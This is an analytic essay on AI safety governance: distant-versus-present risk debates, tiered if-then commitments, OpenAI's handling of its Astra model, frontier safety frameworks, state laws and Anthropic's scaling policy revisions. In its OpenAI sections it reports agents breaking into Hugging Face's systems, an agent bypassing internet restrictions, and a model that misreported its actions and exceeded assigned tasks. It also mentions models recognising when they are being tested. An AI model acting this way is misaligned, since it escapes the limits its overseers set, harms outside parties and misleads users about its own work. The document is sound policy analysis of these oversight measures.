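Federal documents show a more mixed pattern. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk subdomain* analysis used a language model to rate about 1,000 laws, proposals and standards, most of them from the US federal government, on how fully they discuss each of 24 risks. Security flaws, governance failure, unreliable systems, privacy and lack of transparency appear in the most documents. The neglected subjects include environmental harm and the devaluing of human work, which critics of extinction talk often raise, but also the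 more speculative subjects of AI welfare and the risks of many AI agents interacting. If policymakers were preoccupied with the far future, those last two should have received more coverage. The ratings measure only how much a document says about a risk, so a failed bill can score highly without protecting anyone.

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's new priorities included fraud, cyberattacks and child abuse images, so other present harms partly displaced bias, even though the change looks like a distant goal crowding out a present one.

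Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by their keywords. They counted 2,874 papers on safety, the field most concerned with extinction, 2,959 on ethics, which deals mainly with present harms, and 609 that mixed the two. Safety has not driven ethics out of these conferences. However, the count includes two conferences devoted to ethics and leaves out preprints, which is how safety researchers publish much of their work, so it may understate safety's share of research.

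Researchers in the two fields rarely collaborate or engage with each other's work. About 83 per cent of collaborations in Roytburg and Miller's data stayed within one field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined 3,555 papers and found that 95.4 per cent did not engage substantially with the other field. Only 32 papers attacked it. So the fields probably take few researchers from each other, much as specialised committees in Congress can work in parallel. They could still compete for the same donors and officials.

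Marcus says that people who warn of extinction have raised perhaps a billion dollars, but gives no source. Even if the figure is right, it supports the charge of crowding out only if some of the money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. A donor worried about extinction might otherwise have funded pandemic preparedness or kept the money.

### Artificial general intelligence as a guiding goal

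Some critics object to a different distant outcome that AI researchers are pursuing, *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). The term usually means a system that can match people across most kinds of mental work. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that aiming for AGI makes it harder for the field to choose good goals.

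They describe six traps. Researchers appear to agree on a goal that each defines differently, and vague terms make their experiments hard to refute. They present choices about values as purely technical. Money or luck determines which goals researchers adopt, and most people the technology will affect have no say. The remaining trap, "generality debt", is the closest to back-loading. A team that expects its system to do everything can put off deciding what the system is for, and therefore how to test it, and the postponed work gets harder.

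Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also point out that OpenAI has defined AGI in two ways. Its public definition is a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, but according to press reports, its agreement with Microsoft defines AGI as systems that can earn at least $100 billion in profits. They doubt that aiming at profit will lead to the most useful products.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals and share computing power more evenly among them. The reply they take most seriously is that AGI only needs a better definition. In 2023, for example, Meredith Morris and other researchers proposed defining AGI by levels, like those engineers use for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that such work may avoid some of the traps. But they object to having one vision for the whole field, which they say is the main reason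 people want AGI as a goal, and they argue that the term attracts hype however carefully anyone defines it. They don't reject unifying goals in principle, and concede that climate change may require one.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also rejects AGI as a goal, arguing that humans are not truly general and that copying them is too modest an aim. But as its title suggests, it offers the field another single goal.

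The point about computing power bears most directly on crowding out, since a chip that is training a general model cannot run a climate simulation at the same time. But investors bought many of those chips because they hoped for general systems. They might not have paid for narrower research, just as malaria donors in the 1970s did not pay for control once eradication was no longer the goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not estimate how much specific research the field would have done without AGI as a goal.

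### Whether small nuclear wars matter

A similar argument has taken place among *longtermists*, who think that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now, but theirs is about which nuclear wars to prevent rather than about abolition. Some of them care about nuclear weapons only because the worst wars might end civilisation, for instance through nuclear winter, in which soot fills the sky and ruins harvests. At a research fellowship in Cambridge in 2022, one participant heard the claim that small nuclear conflicts essentially don't matter, and wrote *A case against focusing on tail-end nuclear war risks* in response.

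The essay argues that the priority should be preventing the first nuclear strike. Even one strike could escalate, break the taboo on using nuclear weapons, or leave countries too suspicious of one another to cooperate on other dangers. Nobody has enough evidence to say how likely these outcomes are, or whether preparations for the aftermath would work, so the essay describes concentrating on the worst case as overconfident.

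The author also thinks that this focus could make nuclear war more likely. Calling some nuclear wars minor may weaken the taboo against them, and money spent preparing for the worst can't be spent preventing the first strike. Funding was limited because the MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest funders of nuclear work, was about to leave the field. But the author did not know how many longtermists held the view, having heard it openly from one person and more cautiously from another.

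A researcher at ALLFED, a group that plans how to feed people after a disaster such as nuclear winter, replied that the two aims overlap, because stopping a war from growing from 100 warheads to 1,000 requires studying escalation, which also helps to prevent the first strike. The author accepted that the worry about diverted money is "largely moot" if people actually work this way. The researcher added that emergency food plans would also help after a volcanic eruption, and guessed that at least 100 times more people work on preventing nuclear war than on preparing for its aftermath.

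The author still feared that preparation would make nuclear war seem less unthinkable. In another reply, a respondent estimated that this complacency would cancel only about 1 per cent of the benefit of food plans. The respondent noted that arsenals shrank by about 20 per cent after scientists first warned of nuclear winter, which might have reduced the potential damage by 10 per cent, while the number of deaths that people expected from a war had risen roughly tenfold. The author rejected the calculation because nobody knows how much of the 20 per cent reduction was due to fear of nuclear winter.

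Another comment partly supported the essay with statistics on conventional wars. Deaths in these wars roughly follow a power law. A war exactly ten times as deadly as another is only about 0.25 per cent as likely (10⁻²·⁶), so it accounts for 2.5 per cent as many expected deaths. If funders followed expected deaths alone, they would spend far more on the smaller wars. Nuclear wars probably escalate more easily than conventional ones, which would justify moving some of that money back to the worst cases. A longtermist would add that expected deaths leave out the generations who would never be born.

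## How tiered AI safety commitments work and what their top tiers require

Funders and regulators must decide how much to spend on distant AI dangers before anyone knows how likely they are. The companies that build the most capable models have put off part of that decision by tying their strictest precautions to what their models turn out to be able to do. In an *if-then commitment*, a company promises to have a stated safeguard in place if a model reaches a stated capability, and to hold the model back if the safeguard isn't ready. The capability that triggers the promise is a *capability threshold*. Most companies set several thresholds of rising seriousness, and each one, together with its safeguards, is a *tier*.

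The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Most such efforts are still voluntary.

### From a test to a safeguard

OpenAI sets out its commitments in its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the current version's two tiers. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A "Critical" model could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

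A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general aim.

In early August 2026 OpenAI tested Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. That doubt was enough for OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and to begin monitoring every use of the model as an agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself.

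According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra later scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 newer ones in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it had rated Astra Critical, the first model it had placed in that tier, and that it judged the new safeguards good enough for release. One safeguard was training Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

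The procedure depends on tests that are becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now recognise more often when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Companies can partly address this by acting even when they are unsure whether a model has such an ability, as OpenAI did. Several companies did the same in 2025 when they could not rule out that a new model would help novices make biological weapons.

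### Why companies did not adopt the strictest safeguards at once

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment, gives the main reason for tiered commitments. The models of 2024 could not yet cause a catastrophe, but later ones might, and nobody could say when. Companies and governments wanted to prepare for that risk without slowing useful technology more than necessary.

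Strict safeguards are burdensome. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covers, and security rules that could keep out a foreign intelligence service would slow down every researcher who had to follow them. A company that adopted such measures ten years too early would bear these burdens for ten years before the danger existed. Under an if-then commitment, the company has to adopt them only when the danger arises.

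People who disagree about the danger can also agree on the commitment. An engineer who thinks no model will ever help anyone build a weapon gives up nothing by promising to stop if one does. Karnofsky (2024) followed the primer with a list of candidate thresholds that companies and governments could discuss.

Tiered commitments require companies to choose their safeguards well before they apply them. A company that doesn't specify its measures has promised only to think about the problem later. In 2023 the UK government described the design as setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific measures at each one, and being ready to pause if the measures were not in place.

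Critics doubt that companies will honour thresholds once their models reach them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines promises a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if an AI appeared to be deceptive. Models have since met or nearly met the imagined conditions, and development continued. The promises were hypothetical, so no company broke one. But the exercise suggests that an ability that looks alarming five years in advance can seem ordinary once models have it, which would make it tempting to move a threshold as models approach it.

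### How a threshold differs from a distant goal

A threshold and a distant goal both tie important work to something that seems far off. But a health ministry that adopts malaria eradication as its goal is trying to achieve it, whereas no safety team wants a model that can break into power stations. The team's colleagues may still create one unintentionally, by making the next model better at programming.

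A threshold also has no date, unlike net zero by 2050, so outsiders cannot check whether a company is on schedule. A company can also reach a threshold before it is prepared, because a new model can easily turn out to be more dangerous than expected, whereas a country will not reach net zero by accident.

Outsiders can read a government's climate plan and see whether it leaves most of the work until later. Delay is harder to see under a tiered AI commitment. A company that has not reached the top tier has no obligations under it yet, so it can keep its commitment while doing no work on the safeguard that tier requires, and outsiders can rarely see whether it is preparing. Companies do have an advantage over the players in the laboratory experiments who did not know where the danger began, because they can test their models and see when they are getting close to a threshold.

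Suppose a safeguard takes 24 months to build. The company thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that its models will reach the threshold at month 6, a 25 per cent chance at month 18, and a 50 per cent chance after month 24. It can start building now or wait until the threshold is six months away.

| When the threshold arrives | Chance | Unprotected months if the company starts now | Unprotected months if it starts six months before |
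|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 25% | 18 | 18 |
| Month 18 | 25% | 6 | 18 |
| After month 24 | 50% | 0 | 18 |
| Expected value | | 6 | 18 |

If the company starts now, the expected gap is 6 unprotected months (0.25 × 18 + 0.25 × 6). If it waits until the threshold is six months away, the gap is 18 months in every case, because the company needs 24 months. Even that assumes the company can tell when the threshold is six months away. Delaying the start by one month from today would add at least half a month to the expected gap.

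An even chance that the threshold will be reached after month 24 does not justify waiting, because nearly all the harm comes from reaching it early, and the company cannot rule that out in advance. The company still has reasons not to start everything at once. It does not yet know exactly what the dangerous model will be like, so it may build the wrong safeguard, and a tool it could buy cheaply in three years might work better.

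If the company keeps a promise to halt work on the model until the safeguard is ready, the public is protected during the gap, but the company loses 18 months of sales. The prospect of that loss gives the company a strong motive to prepare early, unless it expects to talk its way out of the promise.

### What the top tiers specify

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a group that tests AI models, lists nine companies with capability thresholds. The table covers five of them. Companies often revise their policies, so each entry gives the date of the version it describes. Anthropic also has such a policy, with the most elaborate revision history.

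| Company and version | Example of a top threshold | What the company promises there | What applies below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model that can fully automate AI research | Halt development until it has specified Critical safeguards | At High, adequate safeguards before deployment |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model that can replace any Google team working on better AI, at similar cost | Security against very capable attackers, and a documented safety argument before release or large-scale internal use | Lighter security for models that help with weapons or cyberattacks, and a safety argument before release |
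| Meta, February 2025 | A model that would make a catastrophic attack possible when nothing else would | Stop development and restrict access to a few experts | At High, no release; at Moderate, release with suitable safeguards |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | "Critical" risk in weapons, cyberattacks or autonomy | Extra review and safeguards, with a pause if it cannot reduce the risk enough | At Low and Medium, its ordinary rules for responsible AI |
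| Amazon, February 2025 | A model that fully automates the development of advanced AI and so creates severe risks | No deployment without appropriate safeguards | Routine testing |

Most of the thresholds are more precise than the safeguards. OpenAI gives the fullest definitions. It counts a model as able to automate AI research if, for instance, the model produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. But the framework did not specify which safeguards would protect the public from such a model. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

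That is an odd if-then commitment, because the "then" is mostly unspecified. It could still work well, since a halt is the strongest safeguard a company can offer, and the prospect of one gives OpenAI a reason to specify the other safeguards before it needs them. The weakness is that OpenAI decides which safeguards are sufficient. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, and senior management can approve or reject them, overseen by a board committee.

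Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework had a similar gap. It described models that might reason well enough to undermine human control without anyone noticing, even with monitoring in place. For these models, the company said only that it was researching what to do. But it also runs early-warning tests, which should raise an alert before a model reaches a threshold. In the worked example, an alert would help a company that waits if it came 24 months ahead.

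Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria in December 2025. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. They found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards without saying what these will be, particularly for the risk of losing control of a model. On big decisions such as pausing, most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". All 12 frameworks scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk the company would accept.

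These marks are harsh for a young field, because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which had decades of accidents to learn from. SaferAI, which did the grading, also helped devise the criteria. The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. But a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every point would have scored 54 per cent, so some of the gaps come from choice rather than a lack of ideas.

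A promise with precise numbers can also be undemanding. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set measurable limits for releasing a model. One was that the model should lie in fewer than half the cases on a standard honesty test.

Companies can also weaken a tier before any model reaches it. Fortune (2025) reports complaints about OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at the company, was pleased overall that OpenAI had updated the framework but objected that it no longer required testing of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular use. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks, saying it would address that through its usage rules. It reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues worry that such clauses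 could let the whole industry lower its standards, since each company could cite another's conduct as justification.

### What OpenAI did before and after Astra

OpenAI began working on safeguards for its High tier before its models reached it. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, it described the protections it was adding. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reports that by December the company was planning as though each new model might be High in cybersecurity. Two months later, it released the first model it treated as High in that field. This is some evidence that a threshold can push a company to prepare for it, although OpenAI also had commercial reasons to keep criminals from using its products.

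Preparation for the Critical tier is harder to find. Astra came within reach of that tier about six months after that first High release, and OpenAI then took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to declaring its safeguards sufficient. It moved that fast partly because it had been improving its High safeguards with every release. Security inside the company took more work. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that meeting the new standard had brought great cost and delay, and that many research jobs were still on hold until it could move them to safer systems. It could presumably have avoided some of that delay by building those systems sooner.

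An accident had also forced OpenAI to act. In July, agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model Critical. On 25 July, Fortune reported that safety experts thought the company might already have crossed its own threshold, since the agents had arguably planned and carried out a new attack on a well-defended target by themselves.

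Over the next few months OpenAI stopped or held back work several times, for different reasons.

| When (2026) | What OpenAI stopped or held back | What set it off |
|---|---|---|
| July and August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on its latest models | The Hugging Face break-in, and then the first signs that Astra might be Critical |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet the stricter security rules | The Critical tier |
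| Until 28 August | Its largest planned training run | Both |
| Late September to 1 October | All training and testing of its most capable models | An agent got around the limits on its internet access |
| 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception, and acting without permission, in internal tests |

The Critical tier triggered the restrictions on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* suggests that no leading AI company had previously held back because of what its own model could do.

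Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt is debatable. Some training and testing of Astra continued throughout August in systems that already met the new rules. OpenAI seems to have read the promise as allowing work wherever the new controls were in place, but a stricter reader would have expected all work to stop until the company had set out a complete Critical standard.

OpenAI paused training in September because an agent had bypassed its internet restrictions, not because a model had reached a tier. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. Staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run after someone had acknowledged the alert. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was also unrelated to the tiers. *OpenAI shelves next-gen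 GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model did not always tell users accurately what it had done and went beyond the tasks they gave it. The framework's tiers cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, so a model can be deceptive without reaching any of them. OpenAI described the two cases as separate, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

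Accidents and bad test results therefore prompted most of the interim action. The Hugging Face break-in also exposed a gap between the tiers, because a High rating mainly required safeguards before deployment and these agents were still in testing. OpenAI conceded in August that it needed to go beyond its current framework, and promised to revise it.

### Reviews that do not wait for a threshold

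Since then OpenAI has added checks that apply earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of a major reinforcement learning run before continuing it, ideally in a *safety case*. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable, and airlines and nuclear operators already use them. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability makes models behave in ways that engineers cannot easily predict. It published initial guidelines alongside this distant goal.

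OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. Researchers first train and test it in isolated systems, then employees use it for practical work, and then the public gets access. The model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Training takes place without live internet access, and OpenAI has its strongest models look for ways out of the isolated systems. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, a large improvement since September.

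The reviews still consider a model's capabilities, but they begin whether or not OpenAI rates it High or Critical. They are closer to interim commitments than the top tier was, because they are due with every new model. They also leave OpenAI plenty of discretion. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review a decision, the kind of wording Stelling and colleagues criticised. Most of the evidence that the system works comes from OpenAI.

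Outside reactions to the August pause were cautiously favourable. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called it a positive sign and argued that a company should wait until it meets a safety standard instead of for a fixed time. Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine but that market pressure would affect how long it lasted. OpenAI has not said when it will restore internet access in training and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, has not described the improvements that would justify doing so.

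### What the law requires at every tier

Governments have started to make parts of these frameworks compulsory. Whether the rules apply depends mainly on how much computing power went into training a model and, in California and New York, on the developer's revenue. A covered company must follow them even if none of its models has reached a capability threshold.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
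|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Write one and give it to the EU's AI Office | Publish one, follow it and review it every year | Publish one and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
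| Largest fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic have signed. Meta refused, though the act still applies to it. Signatories have to plan ahead by defining at least one tier that their models have not yet reached, describing the safeguards they expect to need there, and estimating when a model will reach it. A company that expects to have a dangerous model within 18 months, but needs 24 months to build a safeguard for it, would have to tell the regulator both.

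California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but lets them choose their own thresholds and what to do at them. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The requirement could discourage ambitious promises, since "we will halt" is easier to violate than "we may consider halting". The law also makes it harder to weaken a commitment quietly, because a developer that makes a material change to its framework has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

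In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for these laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It describes how the company meets the legal requirements and leaves practices that go further to the Preparedness Framework. The promise to halt at Critical is in the Preparedness Framework, so courts may eventually have to decide whether California can enforce it.

CPO Magazine reports that Illinois has passed a similar law, which requires companies to report critical safety failures within 72 hours and undergo a yearly outside audit. An auditor could check whether a company has started building the safeguards for a tier it has not reached, which a published framework or incident report would not show.

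## Anthropic's safety levels, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. It has since put one of the stricter tiers into effect and given up the tiers above it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the framework's rewrite, has described how staff worked towards both the nearer tier and the more distant ones. Because these goals belonged to the same company and managers, comparing them avoids many of the differences that make comparisons between countries unreliable.

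### Two detailed levels and a promise about the next

The framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic originally called its tiers AI Safety Levels. Level 2 covered the models of 2023. Level 3 covered models that could, for instance, help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. At that level Anthropic had to add stronger barriers to misuse and better protection for its *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a model. A thief who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards.

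Anthropic (2026) says it described levels 2 and 3 in detail but deliberately left level 4 and above "largely undefined" because it couldn't yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. It expected that one company couldn't provide some of those safeguards alone, such as keeping foreign governments from misusing a model. It hoped that by the time models were that capable, governments would see the danger and help. The upper levels therefore depended on a political forecast as well as the company's own work.

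In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3, as a precaution against leaving the hard part until last.

Anthropic had issued nine versions of the policy by July 2026. The table lists the main changes up to May, most of them taken from the company's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
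| 1.0 | September 2023 | Detailed requirements for levels 2 and 3 |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | More flexible rules, with model tests every six months instead of every three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Clearer thresholds for safeguards beyond level 3 |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Fewer kinds of insider that level 3 security has to stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No implied promise to pause whatever rivals do; public goals and regular risk reports instead |
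| 3.1 | April 2026 | A clearer threshold for automated AI research, and a reminder that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, to request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | A revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

When Anthropic released version 2.0 of the policy, it admitted to some lapses in the first year. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It also published a plan for level 3, seven months before it needed one. The plan set out four layers of defence against misuse: access controls, real-time filters, slower checks afterwards, and quick repairs when someone finds a way round the rest. It also included a long list of security measures, many of them already in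 place, such as physical sweeps of the offices and fake model weights that would expose an intruder.

### Level 3 arrives

Anthropic put level 3 into effect in May 2025, when it could no longer argue convincingly that its newest model would not help novices make such weapons. It had not established that the model would help them, and nine more months of work, including a laboratory trial, did not settle the question.

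The main new safeguard was a set of *classifiers*, separate AI programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous material. Anthropic credits the policy with their development. Karnofsky agrees, and stresses how many departments had to help. Engineers had to run the classifiers cheaply on every relevant product. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decided who could have an exemption, and made sure partner companies selling access to Claude applied the same rules. Most of these people had other priorities, and a public requirement backed by the leadership gave them a reason to put the classifiers first.

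Karnofsky is probably right that Anthropic would have done less without the policy, since filters that annoy paying customers are not an obvious commercial investment. But other companies have adopted similar classifiers, and Anthropic might have built something like them anyway because of general alarm about biological weapons.

Critics argued in May 2025 that Anthropic had reached level 3 without keeping its promise to define level 4 first. In version 2.1, Anthropic had already named two capabilities that would call for more than level 3: giving substantial help to the weapons programme of a moderately well-funded state, and dramatically speeding up AI development. It gave some detail on the safeguards, but much less than it had for level 3. In February 2026 Anthropic itself described the later levels as still largely undefined, which supports the critics.

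Anthropic also made a smaller change that month, to which insiders level 3 security had to stop. It had previously said that level 3 need not stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In version 2.2, days before it activated level 3, it extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders and called the revision minor. Karnofsky says that employees had never agreed on whether level 3 covered such people, and he considers the stricter reading unrealistic in the time available. He may be right on both points, but a company that narrows a standard just before it has to meet it gives outsiders little reason to trust its standards for higher levels.

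### What version 3.0 gave up

Until 2026 the policy implied that Anthropic would hold back a model whose safeguards were not ready, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and to carry on if less careful companies were racing ahead. Many readers still took the policy as a promise to pause, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

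In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also stopped attaching fixed safeguards to ever higher levels. The protections already in place are still called "level 3", but there is no level 4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps the same structure.

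| What a model could do | What Anthropic plans to do itself | What it recommends for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve level 3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the few experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments on detection | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with much better security |
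| Sabotage sensitive work it has access to, if misaligned | Describe the model's abilities, its monitoring and the risk in regular reports | A strong argument that models won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automate the work of large research teams | Complete several security, monitoring and testing projects, and publish reports with outside review | A strong argument covering hostile states, the company's own staff and the models themselves |

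Anthropic does not promise to meet the recommendations in the last column on its own. It argues that if one developer pauses development to build safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this has not happened yet.

Anthropic still makes one conditional promise to pause. If it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. That condition will be hard to meet because, by Anthropic's own account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

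### Karnofsky's account of level 4

Karnofsky, whose Carnegie Endowment primer explained the case for if-then commitments, worked with METR on the original idea in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for a rewrite the next month. The case for the rewrite includes three complaints about how the old levels affected people's work.

The first is that urgency faded after level 3. The goals for level 4 were "daunting and abstract". Staff expected to need protection against hackers working for governments. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that within about two years without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Staff could either try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort or make gradual improvements that might not be enough. People mostly hoped the requirements wouldn't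 take effect soon.

Karnofsky also describes pressure on the company's judgement. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds, the policy would require it to slow down on its own, which would hurt the company badly and, in Karnofsky's view, do the public little good. Employees therefore had a strong incentive to conclude that a model was still below the threshold, or that the safeguards were on course to be good enough. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements, but reports feeling the pressure.

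The last complaint concerns the level 3 security standard. To meet it, Anthropic worked hard to protect model weights, especially by limiting how fast data can leave its systems, so that a thief could not quickly copy such large files. Karnofsky considers this a fairly good bet but worries that it drew attention away from the many dull improvements that protect a company against all sorts of attack. A narrowly defined near-term target can crowd out other useful work, much as annual tests in reading and mathematics led American schools to cut history.

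Karnofsky concludes from this experience that a forcing function works best when its target is ambitious but achievable. The company had set its old targets by asking what would make the risk low, without checking whether it could meet them.

### How well the account holds up

Karnofsky helped to invent these policies, spent a year arguing for this change, and then led the drafting, and so has good reason to remember the old version as harmful. But some of the testimony is awkward for Karnofsky, who accepts some blame for the emphasis on model weights, doubts whether the classifiers deserved all the effort they received, and admits that commercial consequences influenced safety assessments.

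Levels 3 and 4 seem to have differed more in how clearly their requirements were defined than in how far off they were. Anthropic activated level 3 about 20 months after publishing the first policy. In early 2026 its leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next major thresholds within two years, so level 4 was then hardly further off than level 3 had been at the start. But people working on level 3 had a list of things to build by October 2024, while those facing level 4 had an outline and a standard that might be impossible to meet. Distance had mattered earlier, because Anthropic left level 4 vague when it seemed several generations away, and it was still vague when it was close.

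Cost and competition could explain the rewrite without any loss of focus, because the old promise might have stopped Anthropic selling new models. Level 3 was not a test of whether the company would honour such a promise, since its safeguards were ready in time and, by Anthropic's own assessment, reasonably cheap. Anthropic quotes a report by RAND, a research organisation, which judges that achieving its strictest security standard is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Any company would be tempted to abandon a requirement that difficult.

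Competition explains the end of the pause better than it explains the drift Karnofsky describes. A company worried about its rivals could still have listed smaller steps towards level 4 and worked through them. Anthropic apparently did not do this until it rewrote the policy, which gives some support to Karnofsky's account.

Anthropic had also counted on governments to help with the upper levels, but by 2026 it thought their attention had moved to economic growth and competitiveness. Karnofsky says this shift was already well known by then and did not prompt the rewrite. Still, it must have made level 4 seem more hopeless, since no company could build some of the required safeguards alone.

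There is some outside evidence of the difficult judgements Karnofsky mentions. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of entry-level AI researchers. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective assessments than the company would like. Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later.

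That looks suspicious, but Anthropic did not use the doubt to avoid work. Crossing the threshold would have obliged it to explain how it was managing the danger of a model pursuing its own goals, and it published a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. It had also activated level 3 while unsure whether it needed to. In both cases, caution required only a report or a set of filters. When caution might have meant stopping for years, Anthropic changed the rule. A demanding tier may therefore be hard to enforce even in a company that applies the less demanding ones early.

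Later events also lend some support to the complaint about ordinary security. In May 2026 Anthropic moved staff from an experimental high-security project to general improvements across its systems, because it judged that these would do more for safety. In August it disclosed that it had not applied its best-known level 3 safeguard on the platforms where outside contractors rate its models' answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that this raised the risk in practice, partly because most of the conversations were short.

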